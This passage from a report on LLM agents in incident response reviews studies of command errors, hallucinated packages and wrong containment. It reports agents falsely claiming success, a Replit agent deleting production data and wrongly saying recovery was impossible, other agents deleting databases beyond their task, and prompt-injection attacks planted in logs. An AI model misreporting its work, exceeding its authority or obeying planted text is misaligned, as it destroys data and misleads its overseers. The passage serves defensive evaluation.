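*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on turning 300 plain-English instructions into one-line commands. The researchers ran each command in an isolated environment and automatically compared its effects with those of a reference command. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) did best, with 74% of its commands judged correct. This figure is approximate because the automatic comparison was right for only about 90% of command pairs in a separate check.

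One wrong answer in that study came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which was asked to delete all empty folders in a given location. The model wrote the correct command, then added another that deleted /dev/null, a special file that many Linux programs rely on. This corrupted the test environment, but a check of the folders alone would not have detected the error.

Newer models do considerably better. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 56 Bash tasks, such as writing an exact piece of text to a file. Three-quarters of the tasks contain hazards such as quotation marks, dollar signs or line breaks, which Bash may interpret instead of copying. A command passes only if it leaves the files and other data in exactly the right state. Six leading models, queried on 31 July 2026, passed 91.1% to 100% of the tasks when the software ran their commands directly.

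Responders often run commands on other machines, and a command sent this way can be interpreted an extra time. If the agent's software puts the command in double quotation marks before sending it, the local computer interprets parts of it first. A command meant to save the infected server's name with the evidence might then save the name of the analyst's computer instead.

Li and colleagues tested this by rerunning the same commands through such a wrapper. They also told the models about the wrapper and asked them for new commands.

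| Model | Run directly | Same commands through the wrapper | New commands, wrapper disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 28.6% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 30.4% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

Most of the commands that failed in the wrapper were correct as the model wrote them. ShellCheck, a widely used checker for shell scripts, flagged only 34.6% of the commands that failed solely because of the wrapper. The fix is simple if the SOC controls the software that adds the quotation marks. When Li and colleagues made that software escape special characters correctly, every command gave the same result as when run directly.

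Telling the model about the wrapper is a less reliable fix. It did not help Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, and it creates a new risk for the others, because commands written for the wrapper can fail without it. The commands GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the wrapper passed only 55.4% of the tasks when run without it. An agent that uses several kinds of connection would need to know which one each command will go through.

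Between 23% and 47% of the failed runs in QuoteBench returned an exit code of zero, the number that conventionally means a program succeeded. An agent that checked only the exit code would have treated these runs as successful.

These results only partly transfer to incident response. Li and colleagues chose tasks with awkward punctuation, so the pass rates don't show how often commands fail in ordinary use. The models had one attempt at each task, whereas an agent that sees an error can try again. The benchmark also leaves out Windows command lines, network failures and login problems, all of which are common in real incidents. The wrapper result probably transfers best, because losses were almost the same when the researchers sent the commands over SSH, the standard way to run commands on a remote Linux machine.

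### Searching the logs

The second step in the CryptoDefense case is to search for other machines that have contacted 222.88.205.195. A faulty search changes nothing on the network, but the later steps depend on its result.

Luo, Piet and Wagner (2026), in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, tested this kind of work with 133 questions about five types of log, including remote logins and network address assignments. For each question, the model wrote a script, software ran the script on the full log, and the researchers compared the rows it returned with a verified answer. They gave each script an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of the correct rows that the script returned:

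F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.947 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.838. On the 53 harder questions, which involve counting events or connecting them over time, Gemini averaged 0.925 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.764. The researchers had developed their prompt with Gemini, which may explain some of the gap.

Every GPT-5.4 script that scored zero finished without an error but returned the wrong rows. Seven of these scripts were for questions about address assignments and failed partly because they did not correctly match network addresses to machines. Responders use the same address assignment records to work out which computer had an address when an alert occurred, so a mistake can lead directly to isolating the wrong machine.

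A partly correct result can be even more misleading. For one question, the script had to find invalid sequences of address-assignment messages. Its precision was 0.998 but its recall was 0.19, so nearly every row it returned was correct, but it missed about four-fifths of the rows it should have found. An analyst who checked a sample of the returned rows would probably have trusted the result.

Some of the errors occurred because a program may record the same event in several formats, and a script that recognises only one silently skips the rest. Gemini averaged 0.755 when given one sample line from the log and 0.947 when given an example of each message format. In the CryptoDefense case, a search that recognises only one of the two formats for outgoing connections could miss the second infected server.

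Retries also helped a good deal. Without them, Gemini's average fell by 0.22, mainly because some scripts crashed, produced output in the wrong format or broke the safety rules. But a retry starts only when the software detects a problem, so it can't correct a script that runs normally but returns the wrong rows.

People make these mistakes too. Luo and colleagues wrote short scripts to imitate an analyst working under time pressure. On the harder questions, the scripts averaged about 0.66, compared with about 0.90 for Gemini in a cheaper configuration. Because the researchers wrote the scripts themselves, this is weak evidence that the model beats working analysts, but it does suggest that a query a person writes in a hurry is not necessarily safer than one the model writes.

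Other studies judge a query mainly by its form, such as whether it runs, resembles an analyst's query or searches the right table. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) reports that 88% of its system's queries ran unchanged on two commercial platforms, IBM QRadar and Google SecOps, while nearly all queries from unassisted models needed manual correction. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) reports that 98.7% of its system's queries had correct syntax and 90.6% were valid for the database's structure. Neither study's figures measure how often the queries found the right events. GPT-5.4's zero-scoring scripts would probably have passed a test that checked only whether they ran.

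The test by Luo and colleagues is the closest in this section to real incident response, because responders also have to find events in security logs. But its logs all came from files attached to Red Hat bug reports, and each question concerned only one log. An investigation that has to combine firewall, login and endpoint records would probably be harder.

### Software packages that do not exist

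An agent may also need software that is not on the machine, such as a library for reading a particular type of evidence file. Programmers usually install these packages by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If the model invents a name, the installation normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can publish malware under one of them. An agent that invents the same name will then install the malware, perhaps on a machine that holds the response team's credentials.

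Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent software package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models and nearly 200,000 responses. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, had a rate of 4.80%. Commercial models have therefore improved slowly, but the large gap between commercial and open models seems to have closed, at least for large ones.

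The share of responses with at least one invented package was lower, ranging from 2.15% for GPT-5.4-mini to 3.39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4-mini's share was low partly because the model refused or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several products by registering one of them. Such registrations seem uncommon so far. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, not necessarily to do harm. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed.

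Small models can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Looking up relevant packages and adding them to the prompt reduced this to 11.5%. These rates matter to SOCs that run a small model on their own hardware to keep incident data in-house.

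Models also tend to accept an invented name that someone else supplies. In an example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), the user asks for help with dotenv-vault-lite, an npm package that does not exist. Of the 17 models tested, 16 treated the package as real, and DeepSeek V3.2 gave an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. One prompt does not establish an error rate, but an agent could make the same mistake if it got the wrong name for a tool from an outdated playbook or a tired analyst.

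The package studies used general programming questions, but most responses to an attack require no new packages. The studies also don't measure how often models invent options for a firewall or EDR product. That rate could well be higher for obscure products, which appear less often in training data.

### False reports of success

A busy analyst often reads only an agent's closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares such messages with what happened in AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures were false reports of success. At this rate, an agent that failed 10 of 100 tasks would falsely report success on about eight of those 10.

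False reports were more common on easier tasks, where agents tended to stop after a brief look around. LLMs that judged the agents' work often mistook confident wording or a long series of actions for evidence of success. A second model that reads only the agent's messages is therefore a weak check.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the study of unread files mentioned earlier, found that every model it tested produced misleading reports, in 59% to 96% of incomplete reviews.

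Neither study involved incident response, and the rates may differ for security tools that return a clear status. But errors during incident response could have worse consequences. If an agent wrongly reports that the CryptoDefense server is offline, the analyst will probably move on to the next step while the ransomware encrypts shared folders. Someone would find the error within seconds if they checked the server's connection on the switch.

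### Agents that deleted live databases

The best-documented cases of LLM agents damaging live systems, including the three below, come from software development rather than incident response. They are relevant because the agents had operator rights, meaning they could change or delete systems in use, and an agent that isolates machines and wipes drives would need similar rights.

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted live data from the production database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building with it. The agent was working on development but could also make changes in production. According to Fortune (2025), it then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit later began automatically separating development and production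 databases and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent found mismatched credentials in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent had access to an API token (a key that lets software control a service) with broad rights at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It deleted the production database and its backups with a single request.

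An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware attributes much of the damage to Railway's system, which wiped the backups along with the database. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, but a summary of The Register's *Cursor-Opus agent snuffs out startup’s production database* (2026) says the company eventually recovered the data. Much of the public account comes from the company's founder.

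TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a third case, at the online course provider DataTalks.Club. A Claude Code agent with access to live cloud infrastructure created duplicates by mistake, then deleted the production database while trying to remove them. The owner paid for faster support, and Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. He then added more backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but changed nothing about the agent.

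These cases show that a valid deletion can succeed in seconds, well before a person could veto it, but not how often such accidents happen, because nobody has counted the agents that had similar rights and caused no harm. After the deletions, recovery depended on whether a usable copy of the data had survived. In the CryptoDefense case, that copy would be the forensic image or the backup, so an agent that could also delete those could make the loss from one mistaken wipe permanent.

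An agent can also go beyond its authorised task without making any technical mistake. The OECD entry attributes the PocketOS deletion to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. The problem began in the test environment and ended with the loss of the live database. The limits of a task may be harder to set in incident response, because an attack can spread to machines outside the original alert and an agent may have good reason to follow it. Instructions to stay within certain systems are weak protection if the agent's credentials also work everywhere else.

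## Containment on weak or planted evidence

An agent can isolate the wrong machine with a correctly written command. In the CryptoDefense case, the Snort alert is a fairly good reason to isolate 147.32.84.165 but a much weaker reason to isolate the file server next to it, even though that server runs the same obsolete version of Windows and could well be the next victim. A model may find the infected server easily and still isolate the file server before checking its traffic. In tests, models have been much better at finding the attacker than at waiting for evidence, and attackers can make this worse because they write some of the evidence.

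### Finding the attacker and holding back

Let *p* be the probability that a machine is compromised, given the evidence so far. Let *B* be the damage that isolation would prevent if the machine is compromised, and *C* the cost of isolating it if it is healthy. Isolating it is worthwhile if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

For an office computer, the harm of isolating a clean machine might be a tenth of the benefit of isolating a compromised one, so a 9% chance of compromise would justify isolation. For a server that a hospital depends on, the harm might be four times the benefit, and the threshold would be 80%. To find the attacker, an agent needs to estimate the chance of compromise well. To hold back when isolation isn't justified, it also needs the right threshold, and it needs to investigate further when a quick search could settle the matter. A test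 that counted only contained attackers would give a perfect score to an agent that isolated every machine it encountered.

In a team of agents, one agent can also identify the compromised machine while another contains the wrong one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test incident in which an analyst agent correctly identified which of two VPN gateways, the machines through which remote staff connect, was compromised. The lead agent had contained the other gateway and refused to change the target, and the final record still listed the wrong machine.

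### The OpenSec results

*OpenSec* (2026) tests an agent's restraint with a simulated attack that continues while the agent works. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to send it out. An LLM plays the attacker, but software fixes the order of the stages. The defending agent has 15 steps. In each step, it can search logs, open an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a web domain, reset a user account or submit its report. Every scenario includes text that the attacker planted to mislead the agent. A fixed program scores what the agent does, not what it writes.

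The paper covers four models. A later post by the same author, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), extends the test to eight and reports results as of 19 February 2026. Each model ran through 40 episodes. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes where the model acted | Average step of first containment | Containment actions preceded by trusted evidence about the target |
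|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 7.8 | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 9.8 | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 70.3% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% | 4.3 | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 76.7% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 72.0% | 10.6 | 39.2% |
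| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 85.7% | 10.6 | 26.7% |

According to the post, every model identified the real threat when it acted. The mistakes were additional actions against healthy targets. GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked harmless billing and HR websites and isolated the machine that the attacker typically moves to next. OpenSec counts that isolation as an error, though some responders would defend it as a precaution. The post suggests that the models follow response routines learned in training instead of the evidence in front of them. All eight models began with the same three steps in every scenario, which is consistent with this explanation, but no experiment tested it.

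Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to be one of the two most careful models mostly because it acted less often. It took no containment action in 15 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage in all of them. In the 25 episodes where it acted, it hit at least one wrong target in 18, a higher share than for GPT-5.2 Codex. With so few episodes, that difference could be due to chance, but the results provide little evidence that Sonnet 4.5 chose its targets better.

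The small sample makes all of these figures imprecise. A result of 82.5% in 40 episodes is consistent with a true rate of about 68% to 91%. The post also lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at this difficulty, so some episodes may be repeats. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, adds that answers were limited to 600 tokens and that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not use step-by-step reasoning because the test did not request it. Newer models, or the same models with time to reason, might do better. Nobody has tested human analysts on the same episodes.

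### A rate per episode, not per alert

OpenSec's false-positive rate is the share of episodes in which the agent took at least one wrong containment action. The rates given earlier for attack detectors are shares of harmless alerts or events, and neither kind of rate can be calculated from the other. Every OpenSec episode contains a real attack, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would isolate a machine when nothing is wrong. The post's opening line makes this unclear by referring to episodes the models "should have left alone".

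The measure also counts an episode once, however many mistakes it contains. The post reports that GPT-5.2 took 0.45 wrong containment actions for every correct one, so about 31% of its containment actions were wrong if the ratio pools all episodes. An agent that took five actions per episode, each with an independent 31% chance of being wrong, would make at least one mistake in 84% of episodes. A security operations center would want both figures, since the share of wrong actions indicates how many actions staff will have to reverse, and the share of episodes with a mistake indicates how many responses will disrupt something healthy.

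In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 employees. When software acted directly on an LLM's verdicts, 2 of its 16 containment actions a day hit harmless activity that resembled an attack. It contained 17 attacks, at a median of 8.9 minutes. A simulated arrangement in which a person reviewed every alert contained 32, at a median of 28.7 minutes, but required 76 reviews a day instead of 6. The simulated company suffered dozens of attacks a day. A real company would face far fewer, so it would see far fewer correct containment actions but might still see two mistaken ones a day.

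### How training can lower the threshold

A score used for training implies a threshold for acting, even if its designer did not choose one. OpenSec awards 1 point for a correct containment action and deducts 0.5 for a wrong one. If *p* is the probability that the target is the right one, then apart from a small per-step penalty, acting raises the expected score when *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > 0, or when *p* is more than one-third. Deductions for wrong actions are capped at 1 point per action type, so wrong isolations after the second add no further deduction. After training on this score, Qwen3-4B, a small model, took wrong containment actions in 70% of episodes.

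Canale had the opposite problem with a triage model. The reward he used favoured closing an alert whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. In all six training runs, the share of alerts the model wrongly closed for unfamiliar types of attack rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. He considers the reward a likely but unproven explanation. Both results suggest that an SOC can't assume a vendor's model has a threshold that suits its own servers.

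### The attacker writes part of the prompt

Evidence can also be planted, because much of what a SIEM platform stores comes from the attacker. An attacker can choose the username in a login attempt, the text of an email or the name of a file. Logging software correctly records these strings exactly as written, and they reach the LLM in the same prompt as the SOC's instructions. Planting text in a model's input to change its behaviour is called prompt injection. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that decoy systems, which defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the exposure because they lead attackers to write text that a defender will read.

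Spam filters and malware classifiers also process attackers' text and files, but an attacker who fools one can change only its verdict and can't make it disable an account. In one of Canale's tests, an attacker with full knowledge of a classifier could disguise up to 16.8% of malicious files as harmless.

An LLM agent gives an attacker more to manipulate, because planted text can influence the action and its target as well as the verdict. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations, analyses that never finish and attacker-directed tool calls. In the CryptoDefense case, forged evidence that the backup server was infected might lead an agent to isolate or even wipe the machine the SOC needs for restoration. An attacker who imitates enough warning signs could also trick conventional containment software into isolating a healthy machine, but not into taking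 an action outside its fixed list.

### What planted text and records have done in tests

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added misleading text to synthetic log entries and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each test had 120 malicious entries. Blunt orders to ignore the evidence never led the model to classify an attack as harmless, but false claims of authority did so for 68% of the entries when the prompt had no defences. When the model wrote summaries, text that imitated the system's own formatting led it to omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. The model had no tools, so the study measured errors in its advice rather than in actions.

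In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to agents that could run commands, testing eight models 160 times each. The share of runs in which the agent executed a planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model.

That zero is less reassuring beside the OpenSec results, where the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action based on planted text in 42.5% of episodes when the text looked like ordinary security material, such as a fake advisory. Crude planted commands succeeded in at most 7.5% of episodes for any model. The two tests define success differently, but together they suggest that a model that refuses planted commands can still act on false information presented as ordinary security material.

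In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. They assumed an outside attacker with no account and no knowledge of the system's internals. The attacker planted text that gave a plausible but false cause for a fault and suggested a harmful remedy, such as returning to a vulnerable software version. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and evaded three tools designed to detect prompt injection.

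An attacker can mislead a model without persuasive text. *HunterAgent* (2026) tested a system that reconstructs attacks from logs, and added forged network records equal to 5% of a machine's daily traffic records. The system's precision fell from 90.4% to 81.7%, while the share of real attack steps it found barely changed. More of the activity it flagged was innocent, which is the kind of error that leads to wrong containment.

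### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

An accuracy figure weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in the test. If a model misjudges one harmless-looking explanation in a thousand, its average accuracy hardly changes, but an attacker who finds that explanation can use it every time.

Canale tested triage models against an LLM attacker that saw only the model's verdict and could try again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attacks as harmless without any interference. The attacker got 22% of the rest closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight, which raised the overall share of missed attacks from 41% to about 74%. The attacker had less success with Gemini 4, which closed 4 of 28 attacks without interference and 17% of the rest after one attempt. Three more attempts did not increase that share.

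The same two models had looked almost immune to a fixed set of planted instructions, which changed the outcome of one case for Flash-Lite and none for Gemini 4. An SOC that tests a product only with a published list of injections could therefore greatly underestimate the product's vulnerability.

The experiment was somewhat harsh on the defender because a real attacker can't usually see whether an alert was closed, although staying connected is a strong hint. But the simulated attacker was a small model on a limited budget, and a determined human might do better.

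### How much the defences help

The usual reply is that nobody should connect an unprotected model to live logs, and that filters, source checks and restricted actions remove much of the risk. Test results partly support this. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time on average with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest defence, which marked log fields as untrusted and limited the model to fixed answers. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports that an added filter raised the detection of planted instructions from 25.0% to 94.5%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless inputs.

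These averages have the same weakness as other accuracy figures. Marking fields as untrusted reduced the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15%, but the rate rose to 33% when Pandey and Bhujang also limited the model to fixed answers. A model can still choose the wrong answer from a short list. A filter that misses 5.5% of attempts is also vulnerable to repeated attacks. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 13 attempts.

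Pasquini and colleagues removed text supplied by outsiders from the records before the agent read them. They report that this blocked their attacks without making the agent worse at its job. This defense would probably work less well in security incident response, because the text it removes, such as a strange username or file name, may be the best evidence of an intrusion.

Limiting the model's authority also helped. Shah found that when agents were instructed not to execute fixes, most models ran planted commands in 0% of runs, although Llama still did so in 30.0%. When Canale let the triage model close only lower-risk alerts for which it stated high confidence, the attacker's success rate within eight attempts fell from 56% to 30% for Flash-Lite and from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4. In his complete system, which also sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, the attacker failed to hide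 any of the seven attacks it targeted, but seven failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%.

Restricting the actions a model can take gives less protection against forged evidence. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes software that accepts only named actions against machines that appear in the evidence, but notes that manipulated records can still change which machines look suspicious.

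Source checks address this more directly. If a log on the infected server suggests that the backup server contacted 222.88.205.195, the agent can check this against the firewall's own record, provided the attacker doesn't control the firewall as well. But the agent also has to judge the evidence it finds. In OpenSec, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked at trusted evidence about the target before 72.2% of its containment actions, more than any other model, and still contained a wrong target in 92.5% of episodes.

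## Automatic checks before an action runs

A SOC can place software between the model's output and the network to reject some actions before they run. The simplest checks are fixed rules about commands and targets, which are fast and don't depend on the model, but they don't assess whether a permitted action is a good idea. Other checks are designed to assess this, usually by asking the model what each action would achieve or by running the action on a copy of the network. These methods improve results in tests, but some come with mathematical guarantees that cover less than they seem to.

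### Rules about commands and targets

An agent acts only through the program that receives its tool calls, so that program is the natural place for rules. Each rule below catches a different mistake in the CryptoDefense case.

| Rule | Mistake it stops | Mistake it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must choose from a fixed list of typed actions | An invented firewall option | A correctly formed request to isolate a healthy server |
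| The target must exist in the asset inventory | Isolating an address that no machine uses | Isolating 147.32.84.156, if that is a real server |
| The target must appear in the evidence | Isolating 147.32.84.156, if no alert mentions it | Isolating a healthy server that a harmless alert mentions |
| The agent can't touch protected assets | Wiping the backup server | Wiping a server that nobody put on the list |
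| A block can cover at most 256 addresses | Blocking 222.0.0.0/8 | Blocking one wrong address |
| The agent can isolate at most three machines in ten minutes | Disconnecting a whole office at once | The first three wrong isolations |
| The tool must accept the command in a dry run, which changes nothing | A command with a badly formed value | A valid command with the wrong effect |
| A second system must confirm the result | A false report that the server is offline | The successful isolation of the wrong server |

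The fixed list of actions probably prevents the most command errors. If the model supplies only an action and an address, tested software builds the command, so the model can't invent an option or get the quotation marks wrong. But the agent can do only what someone anticipated. For example, it can't remove an unusual startup script unless the list includes a suitable action.

Rules can also enforce the order of steps. For example, the program could block a drive wipe until it has confirmed that a complete image exists in storage the agent can't change. This would preserve the CryptoDefense decryption key even if the model planned the steps in the wrong order.

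Limits on rate and scope can delay or block a correct response. If ransomware had reached 50 machines, an agent limited to three isolations every ten minutes would need more than two and a half hours to isolate them all. A SOC could reduce this problem by sending actions that exceed the limit to an analyst for approval instead of refusing them.

None of these rules ensures that a model judges an incident correctly. In OpenSec, the models could act only through a short list of typed actions, but they still applied containment to a wrong target in 45% to 97.5% of episodes.

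*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot with agents that configure networks, found a similar division. It compared interfaces ranging from low-level commands to complete operations that engineers had written and validated in advance. The agents succeeded more often with the higher-level interfaces, but the interface made no difference to how much damage they did to other customers' networks. That damage was limited because each customer had separate routing tables, so a mistake in one network could not reach another. The pilot had only 20 runs per interface on its main task and four per interface when the researchers introduced faults, so it is weak evidence by itself. Still, it suggests that a SOC should restrict what the agent's credentials can reach as well as what the agent can ask for.

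### Undoing changes that make things worse

The best measured example of automatic undo comes from cloud operations. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system of LLM agents that diagnose and repair faults without human approval. Its diagnostic agents can only read. A separate agent makes changes, in batches of at most 20 commands, and each batch goes through the same procedure:

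1. The software records the current state of the system.
2. The agent runs its commands, after a dry run where the tool supports one.
3. The software calculates a severity score from the number of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
4. If the score is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the software reverses them in the opposite order.

Every permitted action must have an undo operation. The system rejects destructive actions or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. A SOC could similarly replace an infected drive and store it instead of wiping it.

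Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o (August 2024 version) on 13 repair problems. It solved nine when it could undo and retry, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs evidently left the system being repaired in a state from which the next attempt rarely succeeded. With undo and retries, the average time per problem was 812 seconds, compared with 73 seconds for a single attempt.

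The experiment used a small sample of 13 problems and counted problems solved instead of damage avoided. Some successes on a second benchmark are also weak evidence about real repairs, because in eight of its 18 problems the artificial fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected component. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work for real faults.

The severity score is a bigger obstacle to using this method against attacks. Isolating the CryptoDefense server makes one more machine unavailable and may break a service commitment. Unless enough alerts cleared at the same time, the score would rise, and the software would reconnect the infected server. A version for security incidents would have to rate an attacker's access as worse than an outage, but the SOC often doesn't know what the attacker can access.

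The opposite mistake, keeping a harmful change, is also possible. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, warn that an agent's change can leave a service apparently healthy while weakening enforcement of a policy. For example, an agent might restore a website by opening its firewall to everyone. The alerts would clear and the score would improve, so nothing would trigger an undo. Erman and colleagues propose giving each service a profile that states what software must check and record besides health, but they have not yet measured whether this works.

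Undo also can't be relied on to restore the earlier state during an attack. The system built by Chen and colleagues allows only one agent to make changes at a time so that it can restore that state exactly, but an intruder can make changes at any time. If an agent reconnects the CryptoDefense server by mistake and the software reverses this a minute later, the server is offline again, but any files the ransomware encrypted in that minute remain encrypted. The system guarantees that severity is no higher after a batch of commands than before it, but severity can rise while the batch is running. In one of the researchers' illustrations, it doubles from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15.

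### Choosing an action by lookahead

Rules can't easily detect actions that are permitted but pointless, such as another malware scan. Hammar and colleagues built a lookahead into their small planning model to filter these out. The software simulates the recovery three times for each of three candidate actions, then chooses the action with the lowest average number of steps. In each simulation, the model alternates between predicting the recovery state and choosing a next action until it predicts that all six stages are complete.

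Suppose that, in the CryptoDefense case, the model proposes isolating the server or scanning it again. If the scan achieves nothing, it only adds a step, so the simulated recovery might take seven steps with the scan and six without it. The software would then choose isolation.

Removing lookahead raised the average recovery length from 13.46 to 20.87 and the share of failed recoveries from 3.00% to 7.75%. Recovery length doubled on CSLE-IDS-2024, from 12.41 to 24.81, but rose only from 14.22 to 17.31 on the malware dataset that includes the CryptoDefense case. Removing fine-tuning had a larger effect on average recovery length, raising it to 25.68.

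Lookahead can't correct a mistaken belief that the model also brings to its simulations, such as the wrong address for the infected server.

Hammar and colleagues prove that lookahead always avoids a hallucinated action if at least one candidate is good, the software runs enough simulations, and

δ > 2*ηJ*(*K* + 1)

Here *δ* is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that any useful action achieves, and *η* is the largest error in the model's predictions of the next recovery state. *J* is the longest expected recovery time from any state, and *K* is the longest that the model predicts.

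This condition is very demanding. Suppose every useful action shortens the expected recovery by at least one step, and *J* and *K* are both 13. Then *η* must be below 1/364, or about 0.003. If each action has only one possible result, a model that predicts the next state correctly 98% of the time, as in the later test by Gao, Hammar and Li, would have an *η* of at least 0.04, about 15 times too high. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so lookahead can still help a model that doesn't meet it, as happened in the test, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

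### What 30 samples can show

Lookahead doesn't help if all the candidate actions are bad. If the model hallucinates each candidate with probability *h*, independently of the others, the chance that all *N* are bad is *h*ᴺ, which falls exponentially as *N* grows. With *h* = 10%, the chance that three candidates are all bad is 0.1%.

A SOC doesn't know *h*, however, and has to estimate it from a sample. Hammar and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, to limit the error. If *ĥ* is the share of hallucinated actions in a sample of *L*, then

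P(*h* ≥ *ĥ* + *ε*) ≤ e^(−2*ε*²*L*)

The SOC checked 30 actions and wanted 99% confidence. Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives a margin *ε* of √(ln 100 / 60), or about 28 percentage points. If three of the 30 actions were hallucinated, the SOC could conclude only that the true rate was probably below 38%. The chance that three candidates were all bad could then be as high as 5%, not the 0.1% implied by the observed rate of 10%. A margin of five points would require someone to check about 920 actions.

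Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat pessimistic because it works for any average between 0 and 1. An exact calculation for three hallucinations in 30 gives an upper limit of about 30% instead of 38%, which is still too high to be much use.

The measured hallucination rate stayed below the theoretical limit but fell roughly linearly, not exponentially, as the number of candidates grew. Hammar and colleagues infer that their system did not fully meet the conditions of the proof, and suggest that it ran too few simulations per candidate. More simulations would probably help, but the candidates are also unlikely to be independent. If a model hallucinates 10% of the time because it completely misunderstands one incident in ten, all its candidates for that incident will be bad, and asking for 20 candidates instead of three would leave the rate at 10%.

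### Abstaining when the predictions disagree

Lookahead always selects an action, even when every option is poor. The framework that Hammar and colleagues published in February 2026 can also abstain, which means it takes no action and requests more information. It abstains when the model's predictions disagree, on the theory that inconsistent predictions are more likely to be hallucinations.

For each of *N* candidates, the model predicts the time *Tᵢ* that recovery would still take after that action. With *T̄* as the average of the predictions, the consistency score is

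λ = exp(−(β/*N*) Σ(*Tᵢ* − *T̄*)²)

The score is 1 when all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. The constant β determines how quickly it falls. In the experiments, *N* was 3, β was 0.9, and the system acted only if the score was above 0.9.

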